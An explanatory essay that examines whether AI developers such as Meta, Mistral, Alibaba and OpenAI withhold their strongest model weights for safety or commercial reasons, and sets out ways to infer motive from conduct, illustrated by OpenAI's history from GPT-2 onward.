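# Why Open-First AI Developers Withhold Their Strongest Models: Safety and Commercial Explanations

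## What was withheld, and the reasons offered

A company that trains a large AI model can publish it for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and charge for access. Several developers that became known for publishing their models have since withheld their strongest ones. Some say that nobody can recall a published model, and that it might help someone cause great harm. Others openly cite commercial reasons.

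On 12 October 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as "our most capable models", and offered them only through its own paid interface and products. Three days later, it put a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, on public download sites. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives as a reason that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", although Meta had not offered its most capable models for download.

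### Weights and access

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model without its developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the license allows. Outsiders can use a closed model only through products or a paid interface offered by the developer or its partners. That interface, called an API (application programming interface), lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and get answers back without receiving the weights.

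People often call any downloadable model "open source", usually too generously. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that most such releases leave out the training code and data, and that many carry restrictive licenses. Their seven-step scale of access starts with models that no outsider can use. Next come chat apps, APIs, and APIs that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). At the far end, a developer publishes weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. The step from API access to downloadable weights matters most here, because a developer can revoke only the forms of access that come before it.

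A flagship is the most capable model a developer offers at a given time. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Version 1.3 had been out since early September, when Meta had still not decided whether to publish that version's weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). So the model that Meta opened in October was two launches behind its best.

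### What a developer gives up

The first loss is the exclusive right to sell the model. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven other companies offered access to it through their own API platforms. A license can recover some of that business. Muse Spark Open's license requires companies above a stated revenue to sign a separate agreement. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, however, Lambert (2026) expects many companies to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

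The developer also loses control over how people use the model. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, it reviewed each customer's application before launch and promised to cut off anyone who used the models for harassment, spam or disinformation campaigns. A developer can do neither when people run the model on their own machines. Flaws are also harder to fix, because people running downloaded weights may never install the corrected version, whereas the operator of a closed model can update it for every user at once.

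Finally, developers cannot take a model back once its weights are public. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one only needs to find somebody who kept the files. In 2019, OpenAI tried to reduce this problem with GPT-2, an early language model, by gradually releasing several versions and watching how people used them. OpenAI later said in a comment to a US government agency that it released the full weights because it had seen no significant misuse.

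### Six developers and their flagships

An open-first developer is one that built its reputation on releasing its leading models or research openly. Meta did so with Llama, its family of open-weight models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) credits Llama with giving the company influence over the wider industry. Meta departed from this approach with the first Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) called "primarily an in-house tool". Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, is another open-first developer, with its Qwen models. Hwang reported in the Korean outlet DigitalToday, drawing on the South China Morning Post, that developers had made more variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, than of Google's and Meta's models combined.

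Moonshot and Zhipu, also Chinese, make the Kimi and GLM models. Mistral, which is French, offered its latest flagship, Large 4, only through an API for about three weeks. It planned to release the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*) but did so two days late (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

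| Date | Developer and model | What outsiders could get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Open weights, in stages | OpenAI |
| June 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | API access only | OpenAI |
| February 2023 | Meta, Llama | Open weights | Nolan |
| September 2025 | Alibaba, its first trillion-parameter model | Closed access only | Hwang |
| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Closed access only | Fortune |
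| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Open weights | Lambert |
| 18 August 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Open weights | Lambert |
| September 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed access, weights undecided | The Next Web |
| 6 October 2026 | Mistral, Large 4 | API preview | Stanciuc |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta, Muse Wonder | Closed access only | Meta |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral, Large 4 | Open weights | Stanciuc |

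### Commercial explanations

The plainest commercial explanation is API revenue. A developer that alone holds the weights can charge for every request, and no other host can undercut it. This is hardly an accusation, since the companies say it themselves. Asked why it had not open-sourced the models behind its API, OpenAI put income first: sales helped pay for its research, safety and policy work. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told a conference call after the company's results that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were moving to cloud APIs. According to Hwang, Zhang added that Zhipu no longer needed open source to get itself known abroad. (GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model all the same.)

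Revenue alone doesn't explain why any company publishes weights. The usual explanation is that open models attract developers, who build tools around them and get used to the maker's technology, and that they reach customers who would never have bought API access. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, explained the company's return to open models in similar terms. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said that startups and developers wanted to adapt models to specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence where customers don't want ChatGPT or its API. The free model can serve these purposes without being the company's best, as long as it is good enough for people to choose it over someone else's.

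Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-Omni, which handles text, audio, images and video, but kept version 3.5 closed. Its cloud division gave a more mundane reason, citing download figures and saying that the Omni models were relatively unpopular with developers. If that is the whole story, Alibaba closed the model because too few people wanted the weights, a commercial reason of a sort but one that has little to do with protecting sales.

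Investors and cloud partners may also push developers to withhold models. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. The GPT-3 paper appeared less than two weeks later, and in June OpenAI put the model on sale. TechTalks read the sequence as a sign that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company. The dates fit that reading, but they don't show that Microsoft asked for anything. Investor pressure can also favour openness. Nolan suggests that Meta's renewed enthusiasm for open models in August 2026 was partly an attempt to regain momentum when it wanted to reassure investors that it could still compete.

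Secrecy is another reason to withhold weights, since they reveal much about how a developer designed its model. Quartz reported that Meta withheld Muse Spark's architecture and code too. Closed developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against it. Keeping the weights private is only a partial defence, because a rival can still collect outputs through an API. But the API's operator can notice a customer collecting millions of outputs and close the account.

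### Safety explanations

The main safety argument concerns misuse. Developers build safeguards into their models and services, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and can delete the code that filters its answers, and the developer can no longer monitor them. Bengio and colleagues concede that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, and that open weights let more researchers look for flaws, but they worry about the small number of people with a strong motive.

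Mistakes about misuse do more harm when a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot take them back. If a closed model turns out after launch to be more dangerous than tests suggested, the developer can restrict access the same day. OpenAI argued in 2020 that because it could not predict what people would do with its models, it "feels inherently safer" to start with an API and widen access over time. That argument applies even to a model that is probably harmless. It could also justify withholding models indefinitely, since a developer can always say it is uncertain about its newest one, unless the developer states what evidence would be enough for release.

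A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will restrict or stop a release. By Bengio and colleagues' count, twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such thresholds in 2025. Typically the developer tests the model, applies mitigations, and then judges the remaining risk. Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model then met the thresholds its framework sets for release. Of the safety explanations, this is the most useful for working out motives, because an outsider can check a decision against a published threshold. However, the developer writes the threshold, and the check is only as good as the test results the developer discloses.

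### Law and size

Legal exposure is partly a safety explanation and partly a commercial one. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of the documentation it requires of general-purpose AI. The exemption does not cover models classed as carrying systemic risk, which include the most capable ones, or models whose licenses bar commercial use or set a user threshold. As The Next Web observes, a developer of a frontier model therefore owes the same documentation whether or not it releases the model openly. This removes one incentive to open a flagship model but adds no penalty for doing so. Liability is more likely to be a deterrent. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model and misuses it.

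The other reason is that very large models are impractical for most people to run. OpenAI gave this as its second reason in 2020, arguing that only larger companies could have used the weights and that an API would serve small businesses better. That was reasonable then, but it explains much less in 2026, when specialist hosts will run a large open model for anyone who pays. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights), of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion, and Mistral promotes it as a model customers can host themselves.

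### Why the motive matters

The reasons developers have withheld models so far help predict what they will withhold next. A company that builds its product on open weights needs to predict whether the next version will be open too, and a government worried about misuse needs to predict whether developers will hold back a dangerous model when no law requires it.

If safety keeps a model closed, the developer should release it once tests or better safeguards bring the risk down, even if the model is selling well. It should also withhold a dangerous model even when giving it away would help the business. If the reason is commercial, the decision should depend on prices, rivals and investors instead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for American open models in August 2026 largely on the ground that Chinese developers were catching up. A developer that opens its models to meet a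 competitor can close them again when the competition changes, even if what the models could help someone do has not changed.

The two motives are hard to separate from outside, because a developer's most capable model tends to be both its most dangerous and its easiest to sell. A strong open model from a rival makes them harder to separate, because it lowers both the price of whatever the developer has withheld and the marginal risk of releasing it, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. This probably happens often, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The companies' own explanations don't separate the motives either. In 2020, OpenAI gave both income and misuse as reasons in the same answer, without indicating whether either would have been enough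 by itself.

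## How to infer a developer's motive from what it does

A public justification is what a company tells outsiders about why it acted, as when OpenAI cited both income and misuse to explain why it sold access to GPT-3. A motive is a consideration that influenced the people who decided. A sufficient reason would have led them to the same decision by itself. These often differ. A company can cite a worry that none of its executives took seriously. Its executives may also share a serious worry that didn't change the decision, because they were going to keep the weights anyway.

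In that last case the decision may be overdetermined, meaning that it had two causes, each sufficient alone. The standard example in philosophy is a firing squad in which two soldiers hit the prisoner at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. He would still have died if either soldier alone had missed, so it looks as if neither caused the death. The same puzzle arises if a developer would have withheld its flagship model to protect API sales, and would also have withheld it because tests showed that it could help someone build a weapon. Proving the commercial reason would not rule out the safety reason.

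### The same-decision test

American courts face this problem when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for letting someone go. Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, phoned a radio station in 1971 about a memo on teachers' dress. The school board then declined to renew his contract. The superintendent's letter cited the phone call, which was protected speech, and obscene gestures Doyle had made at students. A trial court ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision.

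The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). It objected that the rule could leave a teacher better off for making the call than for keeping quiet, because a board with good grounds for dropping him would have to keep him. Under the Court's test, Doyle first had to show that the call was a "motivating factor". The board could still win, as it eventually did, by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the call.

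For a closed model, the same-decision test is whether the developer would have withheld the weights even without the reason it gives. That reason is often safety, so critics tend to suppose that the company had no safety concerns and conclude that it would have closed the model anyway. They also need to test whether it would have done so without commercial reasons. In the table, "alone" means that one reason was enough and the other was not.

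| Would it have closed the model without the safety concern? | Would it have closed the model without the commercial gain? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Safety alone sufficed |
| Yes | No | Commerce alone sufficed |
| Yes | Yes | Either sufficed |
| No | No | It took both together |

The bottom row covers a case that is easy to overlook, in which executives are slightly worried about misuse and also slightly interested in API revenue. They may withhold a model for both reasons together, even if neither would have been enough by itself.

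The test is harder to apply to a model than to a phone call. We can easily imagine Doyle not picking up the phone, but it's hard to imagine a flagship model without the danger, because customers often pay for the same skills that make it dangerous. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them, and without that skill its weights would be worth less to their owner. It works better to keep the model the same and ask whether the developer would still have withheld it if safety tests had found no danger, or if nobody had wanted to pay for the API.

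The Court put the burden of proving the second step on the school board, which knew its own reasons best. Nobody can impose that burden on an AI developer outside a lawsuit, but a similar rule seems fair in ordinary argument. Once outsiders have good evidence of a commercial motive, a developer that wants credit for caution should offer evidence that it would have been cautious anyway.

A commercial motive can be real, and worth knowing about, even if the test shows that it made no difference to a particular release. Similarly, under US employment discrimination law, an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway escapes damages, but a court can still declare that it discriminated.

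### Pretext

Calling a safety explanation a pretext means accusing the developer of giving a false reason to hide the real one. The same-decision test doesn't show this, because a developer can sincerely believe a model is dangerous and also have commercial reasons that would have been enough on their own to withhold it.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* on the same day as Doyle's case. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for low-cost housing, and a housing group argued that the village was hiding racial discrimination behind its planning policy and had enforced that policy with unusual strictness. The justices listed evidence that could support such a claim, including the sequence of events before the village's decision, departures from normal procedure, decisions that went against the factors officials usually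 weighed most, and what officials said at the time.

They found little of it here. The village had reserved the area for single-family homes since 1959 and had applied its policy fairly consistently. The justices wrote that "we would have a far different case" if the village had changed the zoning only on learning of the housing plan. It did look odd that nobody had asked the village's own planner about the request, but the justices gave this no weight because the housing group hadn't shown what the planner normally did. Similarly, an outsider who thinks an AI developer skipped a safety review needs to know how it reviewed its earlier models.

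### What a choice reveals

Economists have their own reasons for trusting conduct over explanations. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy, without assumptions about what they think. A shopper who picks one basket of goods when they could have afforded another has shown a preference for the first. A consistent shopper won't later pick the second when they can still afford the first. Economists came to call this approach revealed preference.

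A developer that could have published its weights but didn't has revealed a preference for withholding them. Withholding weights both reduces misuse and increases API revenue, so we can't infer from a single choice which of the two the developer wanted. Samuelson's approach requires choices made at different prices. For AI companies, that means looking for decisions where caution cost a lot of money, or where publishing would have been more profitable.

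### Timing

If executives decided to close a model before anyone measured its risk, the measurement didn't cause the decision. Timing therefore matters in Meta's case, because a press report said the company was planning a paid model before it launched Muse Spark. Early planning casts doubt on a company's later claim that it closed a model because of a test result, but less doubt on a claim that it was worried all along.

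The opposite order, with a safety test shortly before the announcement, is much weaker evidence, because developers usually test a flagship before launch whatever their motive. Publication dates can also mislead, since a safety report released on launch day may describe tests run a week or several months earlier. The dates that matter are those of the decision and the first test results, and outsiders rarely know either.

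The timing of changes to safety rules can also be evidence of motive. If a developer loosens a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it, it may have changed the rule to allow the release. But it may still have a good reason, because new tests can show that the old threshold was badly set.

### Thresholds

A developer that withholds models for safety would close those that cross a risk threshold, including mediocre ones that few customers would miss. If its motive is commercial, it would instead close whichever model is currently its best and be willing to open that model once a successor arrives, even if the test results haven't changed. The most informative models are therefore those for which the two motives would lead to different decisions, such as a flagship that stays closed despite testing well below the threshold.

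Outsiders can check this only if the threshold is clear enough to tell when a model has crossed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. These are demanding standards for a young industry, although a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have reached 54%. The scores cover only published text, and a company's internal rules may be stricter.

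Developers sometimes make precise thresholds vaguer. Google DeepMind once defined one of its thresholds partly by research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", then replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates". By July 2026 several leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

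Some thresholds also depend on what other companies have released. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's thresholds applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Google DeepMind measured some risks against models already widely available. This approach is defensible, but it makes motives much harder to infer, because a rival's release can give a company both a safety justification and a business reason for opening its own model.

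### License terms

A license shows what a developer was trying to protect when it published weights. A revenue clause, such as the one in Muse Spark Open's license, protects income but doesn't restrict a terrorist with little money. A ban on weapons development does address danger, but it takes almost no effort to write, and anyone planning a chemical attack will ignore it.

A revenue clause is fairly good evidence that the developer wants to limit competition from other hosts, while a clause against dangerous use is weak evidence that it is concerned about danger. The lack of such a clause is also weak evidence that it is unconcerned, since a developer that takes misuse seriously may think licenses are useless against it and focus on the model's training instead. A license also covers only what the developer released. A company may put a revenue clause on its second-best model to protect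 sales and withhold its best model because of a test result. The revenue clause makes it more plausible that the company withheld its best model for commercial reasons, but does not establish that it did.

### Statements and what they cost

People cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have a reason to misstate it. This is the basic problem in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper on how states and leaders make themselves believed, and it applies equally to press releases. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought the idea into AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if they fail to make good on it, whereas cheap talk carries no such risk.

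CSET distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly. A company ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs by spending heavily at the outset, for instance on testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing outside verification. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time; CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models.

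On this view, withholding weights is a poor signal of concern about safety because it is often profitable. Keeping the model off the API as well would be a much stronger signal. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner made a similar point about Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude at some commercial cost, which they compared favourably with the safety document OpenAI published alongside GPT-4. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and her willingness to criticise her own company is a reason to take the comparison more seriously.

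The audience also matters. Zhang Peng of Zhipu spoke about customers moving to cloud APIs on a results call, where investors welcome such news. The same remark to volunteers who build tools on open GLM models would have been a statement against interest. So would a chief executive's warning to investors that the company might have to withhold a profitable model altogether. People writing private messages have no public audience, but they may still want to impress a colleague or a boss.

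*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related question of a signal's "fakeability", or how easily a developer can send the signal without doing what it stands for. Some prominent pledges are easy to fake. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, the accord is voluntary and doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results. A company could therefore sign, do badly, and face no consequences that outsiders would notice.

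### Whether developers keep their promises

A public commitment constrains a company only if breaking it would harm the company, which outsiders have found hard to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned a set of 2023 pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

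The companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Withholding weights protects nobody if a thief can copy them. Meta scored zero, though it was then publishing its leading weights and had less to guard. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public documentation. It doesn't show that a company broke its word, and companies have obvious reasons not to publish security details. Even good security wouldn't show why a company withholds its weights, because companies protect trade secrets in much the same way as dangerous technology.

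Results on later pledges are no more reassuring. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write policies setting limits on severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of them, including Mistral and Meta, had missed at least one part of the promise. That standard is strict, since a company that missed one detail fails along with one that did nothing. Bengio and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outside checks on companies' frameworks were still limited, partly because no standard external audit exists.

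A California law has since introduced fines for breaking some of these promises. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. That is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, and the company can also avoid the fine by changing the promise.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Meta was one of the exceptions, at 46%, and it added 57 new commitments in its 2026 revision. Where the developer had published some account of the revision, a reader could not have clearly identified 70% of the weakenings from it, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

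Zhu used this difference to choose between two theories of organisations. In the first, the people who write the changelog don't see everything their colleagues alter. That would leave gaps, but there is no reason for the gaps to fall mostly on unflattering changes. In the second, organisations try to look respectable to outsiders and talk less about what they loosen, which would produce the lopsided pattern. The data fit the second theory better, but Zhu declines to infer intent, because changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about the new rules they worked on. One weakness is that Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Still, finding where the explanations predict different things and checking the evidence there is the right approach to questions of motive.

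### Comparison

The best comparisons follow one developer through a change in either how dangerous its models test or how much competition it faces, but not both. If a company changes its policy on weights after a new rival appears, and its models test about as dangerous as before, the rival is the more likely cause. Alibaba's change of policy on Qwen3.8-Max is worth examining this way. If a company closes a model after a worrying test while competition stays about the same, that is evidence of a safety motive.

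A rival's closed model is a better test of a developer's motive than an open one, which lowers prices and marginal risk together. If a competitor launches a cheap API and keeps its weights private, the business situation changes but the public has no new weights to misuse. If the developer responds by opening its own flagship, that decision is hard to explain by a fall in marginal risk, unless the developer's own tests or safeguards improved at the same time.

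Comparing different developers gives weaker evidence of motive than comparing one developer's decisions over time, since Meta can fund its models from advertising and Mistral can't. Even within one company, executives leave, investors lose patience and each model differs from the last, so a single reversal in release policy usually has several possible causes. Three reversals that all followed changes in competition, regardless of safety test results, would be much stronger evidence of a commercial motive.

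### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. One multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

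Every number in this example is invented. A developer has closed its flagship model, and an observer considers three hypotheses equally likely: only safety was reason enough, only commerce was, or each was enough on its own. For simplicity, the observer ignores the possibility that it took both together. The developer then publicly says it closed the model for safety. This statement is likely under all three hypotheses, because the explanation is good publicity whether or not it's true. Later, a leaked plan shows that executives had decided to sell exclusive access before the first risk tests. Such a plan would be surprising if only safety was reason enough, but not under the other two hypotheses.

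| Hypothesis (all numbers invented) | Starting probability | Chance of the safety statement | Probability after the statement | Chance of the early sales plan | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone sufficed | 33% | 90% | 38% | 10% | 10% |
| Commerce alone sufficed | 33% | 70% | 29% | 60% | 46% |
| Either sufficed | 33% | 80% | 33% | 50% | 44% |

For the middle row, 1/3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.14. The other two rows give 0.03 and about 0.133. The total is about 0.303, and 0.14 is 46% of that.

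The statement barely helps distinguish the hypotheses. The leaked plan helps much more, cutting the probability of "safety alone" from 38% to 10%, but it hardly distinguishes "commerce alone" from "either". Those two rows now add up to a 90% probability that commerce would have been enough by itself. The probability that safety would have been enough by itself, which is the sum of "safety alone" and "either", has fallen only from 67% to 54%. So although the leak looks damning, it is still slightly more likely than not that the company would have closed the model for safety even without a commercial motive.

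The evidence also does not settle arguments between people whose initial estimates were far apart. Someone who began with 60% on "commerce alone" and 20% on each of the others would end at 72% for "commerce alone" and 23% for "either". They would still think the first about three times as likely as the second, as they did at the start. To change their mind, they would need to know what the developer does with a dangerous model that nobody wants to buy.

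The multiplication also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Ten news articles repeating one press release should count as one piece of evidence. If the leaked plan had included a draft of the safety statement, the observer would need to treat the two as a single piece of evidence, which would be less favorable to the company.

### Objections to the method

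A company's safety team may oppose publication because of a test result while its sales team opposes it because of the API, and the chief executive may agree with both. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Arlington Heights* that public bodies, too, rarely act on a single concern. The same-decision test partly avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the organisation would have done, and doesn't require everyone in it to share a motive. But the observer still needs to know whose view would have prevailed. In Stelling and colleagues' review, eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. OpenAI's framework leaves final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. When leadership has the final say, the safety team's sincerity is weak evidence about why the company acted.

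Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* raises a different problem. Even a company that starts out caring about safety needs investors' money to stay at the frontier, so it faces pressure to act like one that cares only about profit. To the extent that this is true, the two kinds of company become hard to tell apart by their conduct, and the difference between them matters less, at least while the pressure lasts. The difference should reappear when a company has money to spare or when caution requires little sacrifice, so decisions made under less financial pressure may be better evidence of its motives.

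A developer that expects models to become dangerous could reasonably decide years ahead to stop publishing them, so the lack of a test result at that point doesn't show whether it was sincere. An early plan looks like foresight if it covers misuse and what would make release acceptable, but not if it covers only prices and customers. Even then, a short sales document may leave out safety because another team was handling it.

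Private documents can mislead when the party releasing them chooses which ones to release. OpenAI published some of its founders' private emails while Elon Musk was suing it, and each side in a lawsuit will choose emails that help its case. Even a genuine email can give a false picture if the rest of the thread is missing. Documents deserve more weight if they embarrass whoever released them, or if they belong to a full set that a court ordered a company to hand over. Journalists seldom get such full sets without a lawsuit.

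Finally, a developer may sincerely believe a reason that is also convenient. People find it easier to believe in a danger when acting on it makes them money, but the danger may still be real. A surgeon who earns more by operating is sometimes right that the patient needs an operation. The incentive doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a good reason to want a second opinion, because the surgeon might have recommended the operation even if the patient didn't need it.

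## OpenAI, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Of the six developers, OpenAI was the first to stop publishing its best language models, and a lawsuit has since made public some of its leaders' private messages on the subject. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. It released both the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. By March 2023, it would not disclose even the size of its newest model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that OpenAI described growing concern about what more capable models could do, while some observers pointed out that the secrecy began as its models became commercially valuable.

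### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million by his own later count, and left in 2018. He sued OpenAI in early 2024. In his complaint, he called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune (2024) reported. According to The Decoder, he also alleged that OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret for commercial reasons rather than safety. OpenAI responded in March by publishing old emails.

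The most relevant email here is from 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, about an article on whether AI should be open. The article considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes enormously more capable in a very short time. It argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever agreed, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that everyone should benefit from the results but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup".

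Sutskever's email is good evidence that at least one founder had a safety reason for closing models long before OpenAI had anything to sell. It describes a danger and doesn't mention prices or customers. However, OpenAI was a defendant when it selected the email to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. The body of the post, OpenAI (2024), also cuts off Sutskever's sentence before a parenthetical remark. VentureBeat printed the remark, in which Sutskever says that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had also posted a copy of the email, so it wasn't hiding the remark, but anyone who read only the main text would have missed it.

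The remark gives a practical reason for the early openness. Researchers like to publish, and OpenAI was competing for them with much richer companies. In December 2015 Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talent, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. If openness was partly a hiring tactic, OpenAI needed it less once money and famous models could attract researchers. It could then have become more closed without anyone growing more worried about safety.

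Other exhibits from the trial, which opened in April 2026, are more favorable to OpenAI. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he suggested bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The trial record is also more trustworthy than the emails OpenAI chose to post, because each side could add what the other left out.

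The exhibits also contain an early competitive argument against openness. In a January 2018 reply to Musk, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He added that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by continuing to do research in the open, because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at scale. His reply doesn't show that Altman or Sutskever agreed, but people close to OpenAI were making both arguments, about danger and about rivals, before it first withheld a language model.

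### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. On topics common in its training data, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

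In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It noted that its 2018 charter had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding the weights would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It promised to return to the question publicly in six months.

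In May it began its staged release of larger versions.

| 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Fear of fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

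OpenAI originally gave the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million. In May it also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. Its reasons for releasing the 355-million version largely concerned marginal risk. They included how easily people could get coherent text from it, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses.

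The partners' early results were not very reassuring. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the best GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting GPT-2's text had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, in percent. OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need at least 99.9%, because even a small error rate would falsely accuse many human writers. It said in August that the research had made it "generally more cautious", and that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's finding could still change its plan to release the full model.

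OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

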